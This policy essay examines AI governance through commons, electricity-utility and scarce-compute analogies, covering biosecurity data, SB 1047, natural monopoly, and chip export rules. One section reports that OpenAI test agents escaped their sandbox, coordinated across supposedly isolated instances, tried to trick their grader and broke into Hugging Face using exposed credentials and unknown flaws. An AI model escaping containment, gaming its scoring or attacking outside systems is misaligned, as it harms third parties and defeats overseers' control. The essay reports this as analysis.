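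Conditional access offers some control in principle, since a library could refuse its collection to a developer that won't accept safety tests. But most collections are a tiny part of a model's training data, so a developer can do without them. The conditions that commons advocates favour might also conflict with safety. The first CC Signals draft, for example, included an option to allow use only by open-source models, which would reward developers for publishing their weights. Published weights are a fair return for free data, but nobody can recall the copies if a model turns out to be dangerous.

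### Dangerous biological data

Restricting data has a better chance of working where the data is rare, expensive to produce and important to a particular dangerous capability. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2, it left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so that the model would be poor at designing such viruses. But those genomes are in public databases, and other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans.

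It is too late to restrict genomes that laboratories published years ago, but it may still be possible to restrict data from new experiments that measure how changes to a virus affect its spread or severity. In 2026, a group of scientists proposed in *Science* that such data should fall under graded "Biosecurity Data Levels", with strict controls for a few datasets and open access for nearly everything else.

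Commons advocates can accept this, because open access was Hardin's model, not Ostrom's. Törbel's meadow was never open to strangers. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about Indigenous peoples' data, which a community may legitimately withhold from outsiders while its members build it up together. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus genomes, is a working example from biology. It launched in 2008, after Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it feared its people couldn't afford the resulting vaccines. Users have to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and agree not to pass the data on. GISAID can suspend those who break the rules, though scientists have complained that it does so without clear explanations, which is a failure of Ostrom's sixth principle. Under these rules, countries shared genomes they might otherwise have withheld.

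GISAID's rules are meant to make sharing fair and aren't strict enough to keep data from a determined attacker. Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions is also a poor fit for data that could help someone start a pandemic, because it works only if the community can survive a first offence. If a herder grazes one cow too many, he pays a fine and the grass grows back, but no fine will retrieve a leaked file. Controls on the most dangerous data therefore have to prevent the first breach by vetting users and keeping the files on secure computers, much as is planned for medical records in the European Health Data Space.

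The other difficulty is collective choice. Ostrom wanted the people affected by the rules to help make them, and a pandemic affects everybody. The virologists who produce and use the data are a small part of that group, and their careers depend on publishing. Governments should consult them because they know best which results are dangerous, but should not leave the decision to them.

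## AI as electricity: regulating uses or regulating supply

Proposals about data mostly concern who owns it and who may have it. These questions matter less for electricity, because nearly everyone in a rich country already has it, so the law deals with whether the supply is safe, what it costs and when a company may refuse a customer. People have used the comparison between AI and electricity to argue for two opposed policies. One is to regulate what people do with AI models and leave the companies that build them largely alone. The other is to regulate those companies as governments regulate power companies.

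### Ng's electricity and McCarthy's utility

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison famous in a talk at Stanford. insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) quotes him saying that electricity had transformed farming, transport, communication and manufacturing, and that AI was ready to do the same. He meant how widely AI would spread, not how companies would sell it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017), he thought AI was being slowed mainly by shortages of data and of people who could adapt it to a particular business. He compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

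The other policy has an older source. At MIT's centennial in 1961, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", predicted that "computing may someday be organized as a public utility". His model was the telephone system, though later writers have often preferred the comparison with electricity. Computers were so expensive that he expected many people to share one machine over a wire.

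In *The Coming Computer Utility*, the engineer Paul Baran (1967) asked whether the government should leave computer utilities alone, license them or regulate them. Telephone companies were highly regulated and computer companies weren't, and the price of computing was falling so quickly that the line between the user and the machine had become the main expense. The Federal Communications Commission had opened an inquiry into the same problem in 1966. In 1971 it decided to keep regulating telephone lines but not computing, so today's cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, could set their own prices as they grew.

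### The case for regulating uses

Ng's comparison leads to the first policy as follows:

1. AI, like electricity, is an input to almost every kind of work.
2. The supply is inert, and harm arises only when somebody puts it to a harmful use.
3. Rules on the supply burden every use, while rules on one use burden only that use.

Therefore governments should regulate applications of AI and help the technology spread.

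Ng used this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill called for safety protocols before release, outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, according to *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026). Ng objected in his newsletter that it regulated a technology instead of its applications. An electric motor can go into a blender, a car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers liable for whatever people did with their motors, the makers would shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

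Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One of his reasons, close to Ng's, was that the bill took no account of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Ng's argument is persuasive for blenders, but SB 1047 targeted harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and it didn't make developers liable for every misuse. Governments also restrict the supply of some motor parts. Exporters need a licence for certain frequency converters, which set a motor's speed, because they can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The general rule that harm lies in the use has exceptions where a single use can be catastrophic and few people have a legitimate need for the part.

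The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since electricity is one of their examples. Fraudulent email illustrates why they would put defences near the use. A model asked for a persuasive message has no way to distinguish a marketer from a thief, but an email filter can check the sender and the link.

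Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, building products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery around 1900. Their share took another two decades to reach half. Many owners had replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. Owners made large gains when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory.

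In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a national strategy from this kind of history. He argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology than from inventing it, and that spreading it takes many ordinary engineers. His main American example is machine tools. The United States overtook Britain before the First World War partly because its many mechanical engineers carried these tools from one industry to the next, even though Germany had better chemists. A government that accepts this argument will fund training for people to use AI and worry less about protecting a few breakthroughs.

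Ding makes a good case for helping AI spread, but that case doesn't support the second premise, because a country can connect every farm to the grid and still inspect the power stations.

By late 2026 AI had advanced a great deal, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody finds a faster way to test drugs. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a range of defences, above all a society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, instead of relying on well-behaved models or on keeping models away from dangerous people.

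Kapoor and colleagues now study whether AI could automate AI research, because that might remove the speed limits. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

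METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to trick the program that scored their work. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to find out how that program worked, even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

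The premise that the supply is inert was false in this case. No customer had misused a product, and the AI system itself went looking for passwords during a test, which a generator would not do. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the harm came at the stage of invention, before the slow stages of adoption and spread that were supposed to give society time to adjust. They had also expected companies to try out AI systems where little was at stake before trusting them with anything important, and OpenAI's test was meant to be that kind of trial.

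Someone who wants to regulate only uses could reply that testing a model's ability to hack is itself a dangerous use. OpenAI chose to run the test without the protections it gives its products, and it says those protections would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That is a fair description of the test, but a rule for such tests would apply to a developer working on an unreleased model, so it would regulate supply even if it were called a rule on use.

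The other reply is that better defences would have limited the damage. The agents used login credentials left exposed on the public internet, and cleaning those up is the kind of resilience Kapoor and colleagues want. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI was in a better position to stop them than Hugging Face. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during an earlier test, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. After an outage, OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7, one day before the agents got out again.

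Governments regulate the supply of electricity as well as its uses. Testing laboratories have certified electrical appliances since the 1890s, and regulators inspect dams and nuclear plants. After a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in 2003, Congress made reliability standards mandatory for the companies that run the grid. The history of electricity supports regulating AI's uses but gives no reason to exempt its suppliers.

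### One supplier or several

The argument for treating AI as a utility has different premises:

1. AI, or the cloud computing it runs on, is essential to modern life.
2. Its supply tends towards monopoly.
3. If a monopoly supplies something essential, the law should make it charge fair prices, treat customers equally and serve everyone who asks.

Therefore governments should impose these duties on AI or cloud companies.

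The duties of equal treatment and service come from *common carriage*, an old body of law that required ferries, and later railways and telephone companies, to serve anyone who paid a reasonable price. Before ChatGPT existed, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania (2022) argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that some machine-learning services might need similar rules. He would use them to address high prices, intrusive data collection and "algorithmic redlining", in which software gives some neighbourhoods worse service.

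A *natural monopoly* is a market in which one firm can supply the whole output more cheaply than any two could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing the quantity Q, the condition is that

C(Q) < C(q) + C(Q − q)

for every way of dividing Q between two firms. This usually happens when a firm has to pay a large fixed cost before it can serve anybody. Having only one seller isn't enough, because a company may have got there by buying its rivals or holding a patent.

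AI models have a large fixed cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training and about $2 billion on running its models for customers. The table compares these costs with those of power lines in an invented town, assuming two suppliers split the same customers.

| | Fixed cost | Cost of serving customers | One supplier | Two suppliers | Extra cost |
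|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines in a town | $90 million | $10 million | $100 million | $190 million | 90% |
| AI, if the rival repeats all the research | $5 billion | $2 billion | $7 billion | $12 billion | 71% |
| AI, if the rival catches up for a tenth of the research cost | $5 billion | $2 billion | $7 billion | $7.5 billion | 7% |

All three rows meet the definition, because duplicating any of the fixed cost makes two firms cost more than one. The policy should depend on how much more they cost and what customers get for the money. A second set of wires brings the same electricity to the same houses, but a second AI company may offer a model that is better at writing code, and it gives the first company a reason to keep its prices down. The formula doesn't account for either benefit, because it treats the firms' products as identical and leaves out their prices.

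The third row may be closer to the present market for models. Some legal scholars argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, citing DeepSeek as evidence that a company can match the best model cheaply if it waits about six months. Many Chinese developers also publish their model weights, which lets other companies sell access to the same model. This competition is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly in ordinary AI services. It is less reassuring for a customer that needs the very best model and can't wait six months, such as a bank trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do.

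### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia dominates AI chip design, but Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and Google trains its models on its own. Their success suggests that Nvidia's position owes more to good products and the software built around them than to a cost structure that leaves room for only one firm. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is a better candidate for a natural monopoly. These machines took decades to develop, and the world buys only a few dozen a year, so a second manufacturer would have to repeat an enormous expense for a share of a small market. But ASML sells to chipmakers rather than households, and an American utility commission has no authority over its prices.

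Cloud computing has three large sellers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* gives Amazon 29% of revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, and calls the cloud an essential utility. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results:

29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410

If none of the other firms has more than 5% of the market, they add at most 190 points, for a total of no more than 1,600. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. By that measure the cloud market is moderately concentrated, and the fact that three companies each run data centres around the world is evidence against a natural monopoly.

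Cloud companies can have power over customers who find it hard to leave. Moving a large company's data and rewriting its software for another provider can cost more than a few years of high prices. From January 2027, the European Union's Data Act bans providers from charging customers to switch. This remedy doesn't depend on the cloud being a natural monopoly, and it improves competition instead of replacing it with a price set by officials.

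The more serious problem may be companies that operate at several layers of the AI industry. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds concentration both within these layers and across them. Google designs chips, builds models, puts them into its search engine, and rents out computers, including to AI companies whose models compete with its own. It could give those competitors worse terms or make them wait longer for chips.

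American law dealt with a similar conflict in 1906, when Congress barred railways from hauling most goods they had produced themselves. A railway that owned coal mines could otherwise have charged rival mines more for transport. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* includes structural separation, which would keep cloud companies out of certain businesses, and neutrality requirements, which would make them treat customers alike. These rules are the most useful part of utility law for AI because they address a specific conflict of interest and work whether a market has one dominant supplier or three.

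### Intelligence on a meter

OpenAI's leaders have also compared AI to a utility. The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* reports a talk Altman gave in March 2026 at a conference for infrastructure investors. He described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water, and "use it for whatever they want". He proposed to "flood the market", warning that a shortage would either raise the price until only rich people could afford it or force society to plan centrally what to use it for.

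Altman borrows metered billing from electricity but leaves out the commission that sets the price. Increasing supply as much as he proposes would require OpenAI and its partners to build many data centres, which made the argument convenient to present to investors. He may still be right that more supply would lower prices, but that would result from competition and investment rather than public utility law.

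OpenAI had already proposed a "Right to AI". Lehane (2025), in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, writing as the company's head of policy, called AI a basic building block of life, "akin to electricity or clean water". He wanted useful free tools to be widely available and customers to be able to take their data to a competitor. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* repeated the proposal in April 2026, in the same list as its public wealth fund. (Some researchers use the phrase differently, for a community's right to help govern the AI systems that affect it.)

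Salvaggio considers OpenAI's list marketing presented as policy. He points out that the company had lobbied against SB 1047, which contained several of the same ideas, including audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. He acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a single state making the rules. OpenAI also uses the list to ask governments to build energy infrastructure for AI faster, so the company would benefit from public spending on the right it proposes.

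The best historical argument for a right of access comes from rural America in the 1930s. Gioino writes that only about 10% of people there had electricity, because private companies wouldn't serve places where they couldn't make a profit. Some companies ran "spite lines" to stop farmers from forming cooperatives. Tech Policy Press' *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* warns of a similar divide between people who can afford advanced AI and people who can't.

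Many farms went without electricity because running a wire to each one was expensive. AI doesn't have this problem, since anyone with a phone and an internet connection can reach a model, and Lehane says that most of OpenAI's users pay nothing. The divide is in quality, because paying customers can use stronger models for longer. A right to electricity doesn't need to address such differences, since a farmhouse and a steel mill get the same electricity in different amounts. A right to a million tokens a month would mean very little unless the law also specified how good the model had to be, and lawmakers would have to revise that standard every few months.

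Setting prices would be equally awkward. A commission usually lets a power company collect

operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Under rate-of-return regulation, a $50 billion data centre with an allowed return of 10% would entitle its owner to $5 billion a year on top of costs and depreciation. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this kind of regulation can lead companies to invest more than they need to, because every dollar of approved capital earns a return. This causes some waste when companies build power lines, but with AI it would reward them for building as much computing capacity as regulators would approve. People who think AI is already advancing too fast would be unlikely to want that.

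### Customers who shouldn't be served

Unlike power companies, which supply current without asking what customers do with it, AI companies restrict how their models are used. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they close the accounts of people who misuse them. A strict duty to serve would remove that protection. Altman's phrase "whatever they want" doesn't describe what OpenAI sells now, and in its April list OpenAI calls for audits of the most capable models and plans for containing dangerous ones.

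A common carrier can't turn down a lawful shipment merely because it is dangerous. In 2009 the Union Pacific railway tried to avoid carrying chlorine, a poisonous gas, on some long routes through cities, and the federal railway regulator ruled that it had to offer a rate. That rule makes sense for chlorine, which water companies need and which safety rules can make reasonably safe to move, but it would be a bad rule for an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

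Defenders of utility regulation can rightly reply that a duty to serve has never been absolute. Power companies may disconnect customers who don't pay, steal electricity or have dangerous wiring, and new buildings usually have to pass an electrical inspection before they get power. A law on AI could likewise require companies to serve the public on equal terms while listing the grounds for refusal.

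This would also answer a legitimate complaint about private power. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* objects to companies deciding unilaterally which information and services people can reach. Under a utility law, a legislature would set the grounds for refusing service, and customers who were cut off could appeal to a regulator.

Dangerous customers are much harder to identify among AI users than among electricity customers. An inspector can see bad wiring, which is dangerous whatever the owner intends. But a security engineer and a criminal may ask a model the same question about a software flaw, so the AI company has to judge who is asking and why. Doing so for every customer would require extensive identity checks, which would exclude some of the people a right to AI is supposed to help.

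A power company can normally disconnect one house without blacking out the country, but access to AI can be harder to cut off selectively. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the company disabled the models for every customer within hours, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

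Because models differ in capability, the duty to provide access could sensibly differ too. Companies could owe everyone access to ordinary models on equal terms but offer the most dangerous abilities only to customers they have vetted, such as hospitals and security teams. Lehane's proposal already suggests such a division, since he says that the right to AI does not mean "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". Somebody would have to test each model to decide which group it belonged in, and repeat the test as defences improved.

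Disconnecting customers would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the research model behind most of the attack had no customers. The plant safety code in utility law fits that case because it applies to a power station before it sells any electricity. An equivalent code for AI developers could require secure test environments, outside inspections, and staff with the authority and duty to stop a test when an alarm goes off.

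## Compute as a scarce supply: public computers and national quotas

Sellers of AI chips can't supply everyone who asks, as a power company in a rich country normally can, and the highest bidders usually get the chips. Some governments have responded by providing compute to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. The United States has also tried to limit how many chips other countries may buy. Officials who defend such policies sometimes compare compute to oil, which is scarce for different reasons.

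### Why there isn't enough compute

The limit on compute is how fast companies can build the machines and connect them to power. A factory for advanced chips takes years and many billions of dollars to build. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which only a few companies make. Oil is scarce because the ground holds a limited amount and much of it is expensive to extract, but the silicon in chips comes from sand, which is plentiful.

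Power can run short even when chips are available. According to seldon.report's *The Undercurrent, Week 43* (2026), a digest of technology news, in October Amazon was storing billions of dollars' worth of server racks that it had no electricity to run. Data centre developers faced five-year waits for high-voltage substations, and some were buying insurance against late fees of $5 million a day.

Sastry and colleagues argue that handing out chips does little for many poorer countries, because they lack the electricity or water supply for a large data centre. They suggest that reserving cheap time on existing computers elsewhere would help sooner.

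Compute is poorly suited to hoarding because unused capacity can't be saved. An oil company that pumps less this year can sell the oil left in the ground later, but if a chip factory stands idle for a year, its owner never gets that year's production back. The work an idle chip could have done is lost in the same way.

### Stockpiling chips

Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the world's best AI chips at market prices, then sell them or rent them out at a chosen pace. They cite the oil exporters' group OPEC, central banks and the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve as signs that such a reserve is feasible. The United States has stored crude oil in the petroleum reserve since the 1970s, to release when supplies fail.

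In one of their examples, the reserve's managers review the evidence every six months. If AI is advancing too quickly for society to adapt, buyers get half the chips they ordered and the reserve keeps the other half for at least six months. Companies would keep the chips they already had, so this would slow AI down without reversing it.

Keeping chips idle is expensive. At €2 an hour, a reserve of 100,000 chips gives up

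100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × €2 = €1.75 billion

in rent each year, minus the electricity and other running costs it saves. Meanwhile better chips come out and the stored ones lose value, whereas a barrel of crude from 1980 is still a barrel of crude.

Sastry and colleagues would reduce the waste by letting the reserve's chips do other work, such as rendering graphics or running low-risk AI projects. That would recover much of the money but make the reserve harder to run, because its managers would have to check what every customer was doing with the chips, whereas the managers of an oil reserve only have to store the oil.

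A government that suddenly needs compute, to design a vaccine or repair software during a cyberattack, would probably do better with a right to interrupt other people's computing work than with a stockpile of chips modeled on oil reserves. Chips already in use are installed, cooled and connected. The Defense Production Act gives the US government a similar right for purchases, letting it put its orders ahead of other customers' orders.

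OPEC is a closer match for another idea that Sastry and colleagues examine, a legal limit on how many AI chips companies may make each year. They say the limit would raise prices, which would hurt people who already struggle to afford compute, and lead chipmakers to invest less in new factories. They add that the government couldn't choose who got the chips. Unlike OPEC's members, who can tolerate quotas partly because they still own the oil they don't pump, a chipmaker under a quota would have nothing extra to sell later.

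### Public computers

The more common response to scarcity is to share out computing time. Garrido-Merchán counts the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, as compute held in common. They are a commons only in a loose sense, because governments set most of the rules and users apply for time.

| | Size | Who can apply | How users get time |
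|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | A pilot since January 2024, with more than 400 projects by mid-2025 | Researchers and teachers at American institutions, and some small companies | Reviewers assess proposals and match them to a computer or to cloud credits |
| CalCompute, California | A 2025 law ordered a plan, due by 1 January 2027 | For the plan to settle | For the plan to settle |
| AI factories, European Union | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | Start-ups and smaller companies, free of charge; researchers | Quick approval for up to 5,000 GPU-hours, fuller review for larger requests |
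| IndiaAI Mission, India | About 38,000 chips by late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Approved users rent from private suppliers, and the government pays up to 40% |

NAIRR's pilot depends on existing government supercomputers and on donations from technology companies. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the full programme over six years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly twice that on computing power for research and training in 2024 alone.

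Europe's quick approvals are designed for small companies that are experimenting. They provide 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 64 chips for about three days. The next level allows up to 50,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what it took to train Apertus, the open Swiss model.

India's scheme can support much bigger projects. In 2025 it gave the start-up Sarvam AI six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100s to build a language model for India. The Apertus run used the same number of chips at its peak.

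If all 38,000 of India's chips ran without a break for a year, they would provide about 333 million GPU-hours, roughly 55 times what Apertus needed. But Colossus, a private cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, already had about 200,000 chips in early 2025. India's more than 1.4 billion people were therefore sharing about a fifth as many chips as xAI had in that one cluster, and many of India's were older or slower models.

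### A slice of compute for everyone

On a podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman wondered about "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would get a slice of the computing power behind some future model, which they could use, sell, or donate to something like cancer research.

An equal share sounds grander than it is. If Google divided the 3.2 quadrillion tokens it handles each month among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get

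3.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 390,000 tokens a month

which is about three novels' worth of reading and writing. That is plenty for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day, but an AI agent working on a large program could use it up in less than an hour.

The right to sell matters most in Altman's idea. If people can sell their slice of compute, the scheme is a cash payment whose value rises and falls with the price of chips. If they can't, many slices will go unused. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists prefer giving people money to giving them goods, for reasons that apply well here.

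The case for giving compute instead of money is stronger for a research programme, because a university can spend a cash grant on anything its terms allow, while the operator of a public computer can choose which projects run and check on them later.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The best-developed plan for rationing compute between countries was the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued it in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains the rule's three tiers.

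The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, which could buy almost without limit. The bottom tier contained China, Russia and about twenty other countries, which stayed almost entirely cut off. Most of the world was in the middle tier. The law firm O'Melveny lists India, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and Israel among the countries that would have faced caps.

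The rule measured chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

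Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives the same figure and adds that a country could double its quota through an agreement with the American government. Nvidia's later B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so the same quota would have covered fewer than half as many chips.

Several exemptions loosened the caps. A single buyer in a middle-tier country could get 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Data centre companies based in those countries could apply for larger allowances if they met strict security rules. BIS meant to keep these allowances about a year behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models.

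Big cloud companies from top-tier countries could also get general permission to build abroad, within limits on where they put their chips. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put no more than 250,000 outside the top tier, and no more than 70,000 in any one middle-tier country.

Gibson Dunn describes the rule as an attempt to use America's lead in chips as leverage to get other countries to develop AI under the supervision of the United States and its allies. The caps fit that description much better than they fit any idea of fair shares, since India and Iceland had the same cap of 50,000 chips, or one for every 29,000 Indians and one for every eight Icelanders.

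### Withdrawal and replacement

Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS justified the decision by saying the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It also promised a replacement.

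The replacement took 18 months. In GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Congress's watchdog pointed out that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, because BIS had announced its end in a press release but never formally repealed it. Meanwhile, the administration negotiated country by country. In November 2025, for instance, it approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also set a sort of quota for China, limiting licensed shipments of a chip there to half of what American customers receive.

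BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the replacement, which has no general cap for each country. Sellers need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned.

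Nvidia and banks reacted immediately. seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. Banks withheld about $500 million of credit from a Singapore cloud company that had planned to lease computers to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

Under a quota, a buyer at least knows how many chips it can get. Under the new rule, a data centre in Malaysia could in principle get far more than 50,000 chips, or none, depending on its customers and how officials judge its application. That suits a government worried about who uses the chips, but makes planning harder for everybody else.

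### Compute as the new oil

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. In its announcement, quoted in Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026), the department said that the twentieth century depended on oil and steel, while the twenty-first "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, made the same comparison at a briefing and, according to the Italian news site Decode39, added "and so we're aligning our supply chains accordingly".

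The declaration itself, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints, doesn't mention oil. The signatories say they want to reduce "coercive dependencies", keep sensitive technology away from hostile countries and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. Seven countries signed at the launch and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June.

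Oil-importing governments made much stronger commitments to each other than the members of Pax Silica have. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the United States and other importers set up the International Energy Agency. Most of its members must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net oil imports, and they have agreed to share oil in a severe shortage. Pax Silica has no stockpile and no duty to share. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused, though he thinks well of its potential. Being one of the seven founders did not keep Singapore off the American licensing list eleven months later.

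The lack of a stockpile may not matter much, because a chip embargo does harm more slowly than an oil embargo. A country that loses its oil imports has to start rationing petrol within weeks or months, while a country that can't buy new chips falls behind but can keep using its old ones for years. Countries that rent their compute from abroad don't have this protection, since a foreign cloud company can cut them off within hours.

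The comparison with oil better explains why countries want more than one supplier. Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, and a war there would interrupt production for everybody. The comparison also suggests a risk for countries that control supply. When OPEC's members raised prices in the 1970s, importers drilled in Alaska and the North Sea and built cars that used less petrol. Chips are harder to replace than crude, but a buyer who fears being cut off has a reason to invest in other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

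### Fairness, leverage and safety

People use "rationing" for policies with different aims. Some want fairness between users, so that a university can do research that otherwise only Google could afford. Others want leverage over foreign governments. A third group wants safety, which may mean slowing AI down or directing compute towards less dangerous work. Sastry and colleagues' account of allocation helps separate these aims.

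"Positive redistribution" is the term for policies that give compute to people or countries that lack it. Examples include NAIRR, the European AI factories, India's subsidies and universal basic compute. "Negative redistribution" makes compute harder for particular countries to get, and the Diffusion Rule used it to create leverage.

Fairness and leverage can conflict even when a government has good intentions. Sastry and colleagues observe that a government may reasonably prefer to send chips to countries that can prevent smuggling and misuse, but those countries tend to be rich. A strict security test would leave poor countries with even less compute.

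Neither kind of redistribution does much for safety by itself. The Diffusion Rule required good security for advanced models and data centres abroad, which could have made theft harder. But it left American companies, which were building the most capable models in 2025, free to train whatever they liked at home. The chip quota and the compute reserve address safety more directly because they would slow everyone, as would a treaty limiting the size of training runs. They also require someone to control the pace of an entire technology, a power that Sastry and colleagues say societies rarely give to policymakers.

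Sastry and colleagues discuss a "CERN for AI", a jointly owned research centre named after the European physics laboratory, in which governments would share the cost of a very large computer. Members could agree to stop before the project's next stage if one of them had serious safety concerns. The scarcity of chips could also help members trust each other, because a country that has put most of its chips into the shared project is less likely to be hiding another of the same size.

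### Whether public compute speeds up the race

Many supporters of public compute worry that a few companies are racing to build the most powerful AI and cutting corners on safety. Critics reply that governments make this worse by paying for more competitors. The EU, for example, plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, partly so that Europeans can train very large models of their own.

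Today's programmes are mostly too small to speed up the leaders. While chip factories are at full capacity, a chip a government buys is one a company doesn't get, so in the short run public buying mostly changes who does the computing. Over several years, though, the extra orders encourage chipmakers to build more factories, and researchers who learned on public computers go to work for AI companies. The objection is therefore weak against NAIRR but fairly strong against the gigafactories.

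The usual defence of public compute is that it pays for safety research and lets outsiders examine AI models. Testing a model takes far less compute than training one. Suppose researchers put a million questions to a model the size of Apertus, with 70 billion weights, and each question and answer takes 1,000 tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, the test needs

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10⁶ × 1,000) = 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

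or about one part in 48,000 of what training took. Experiments that retrain a model to see how it acquires a dangerous habit cost more, but many of them would still fit within a modest public programme.

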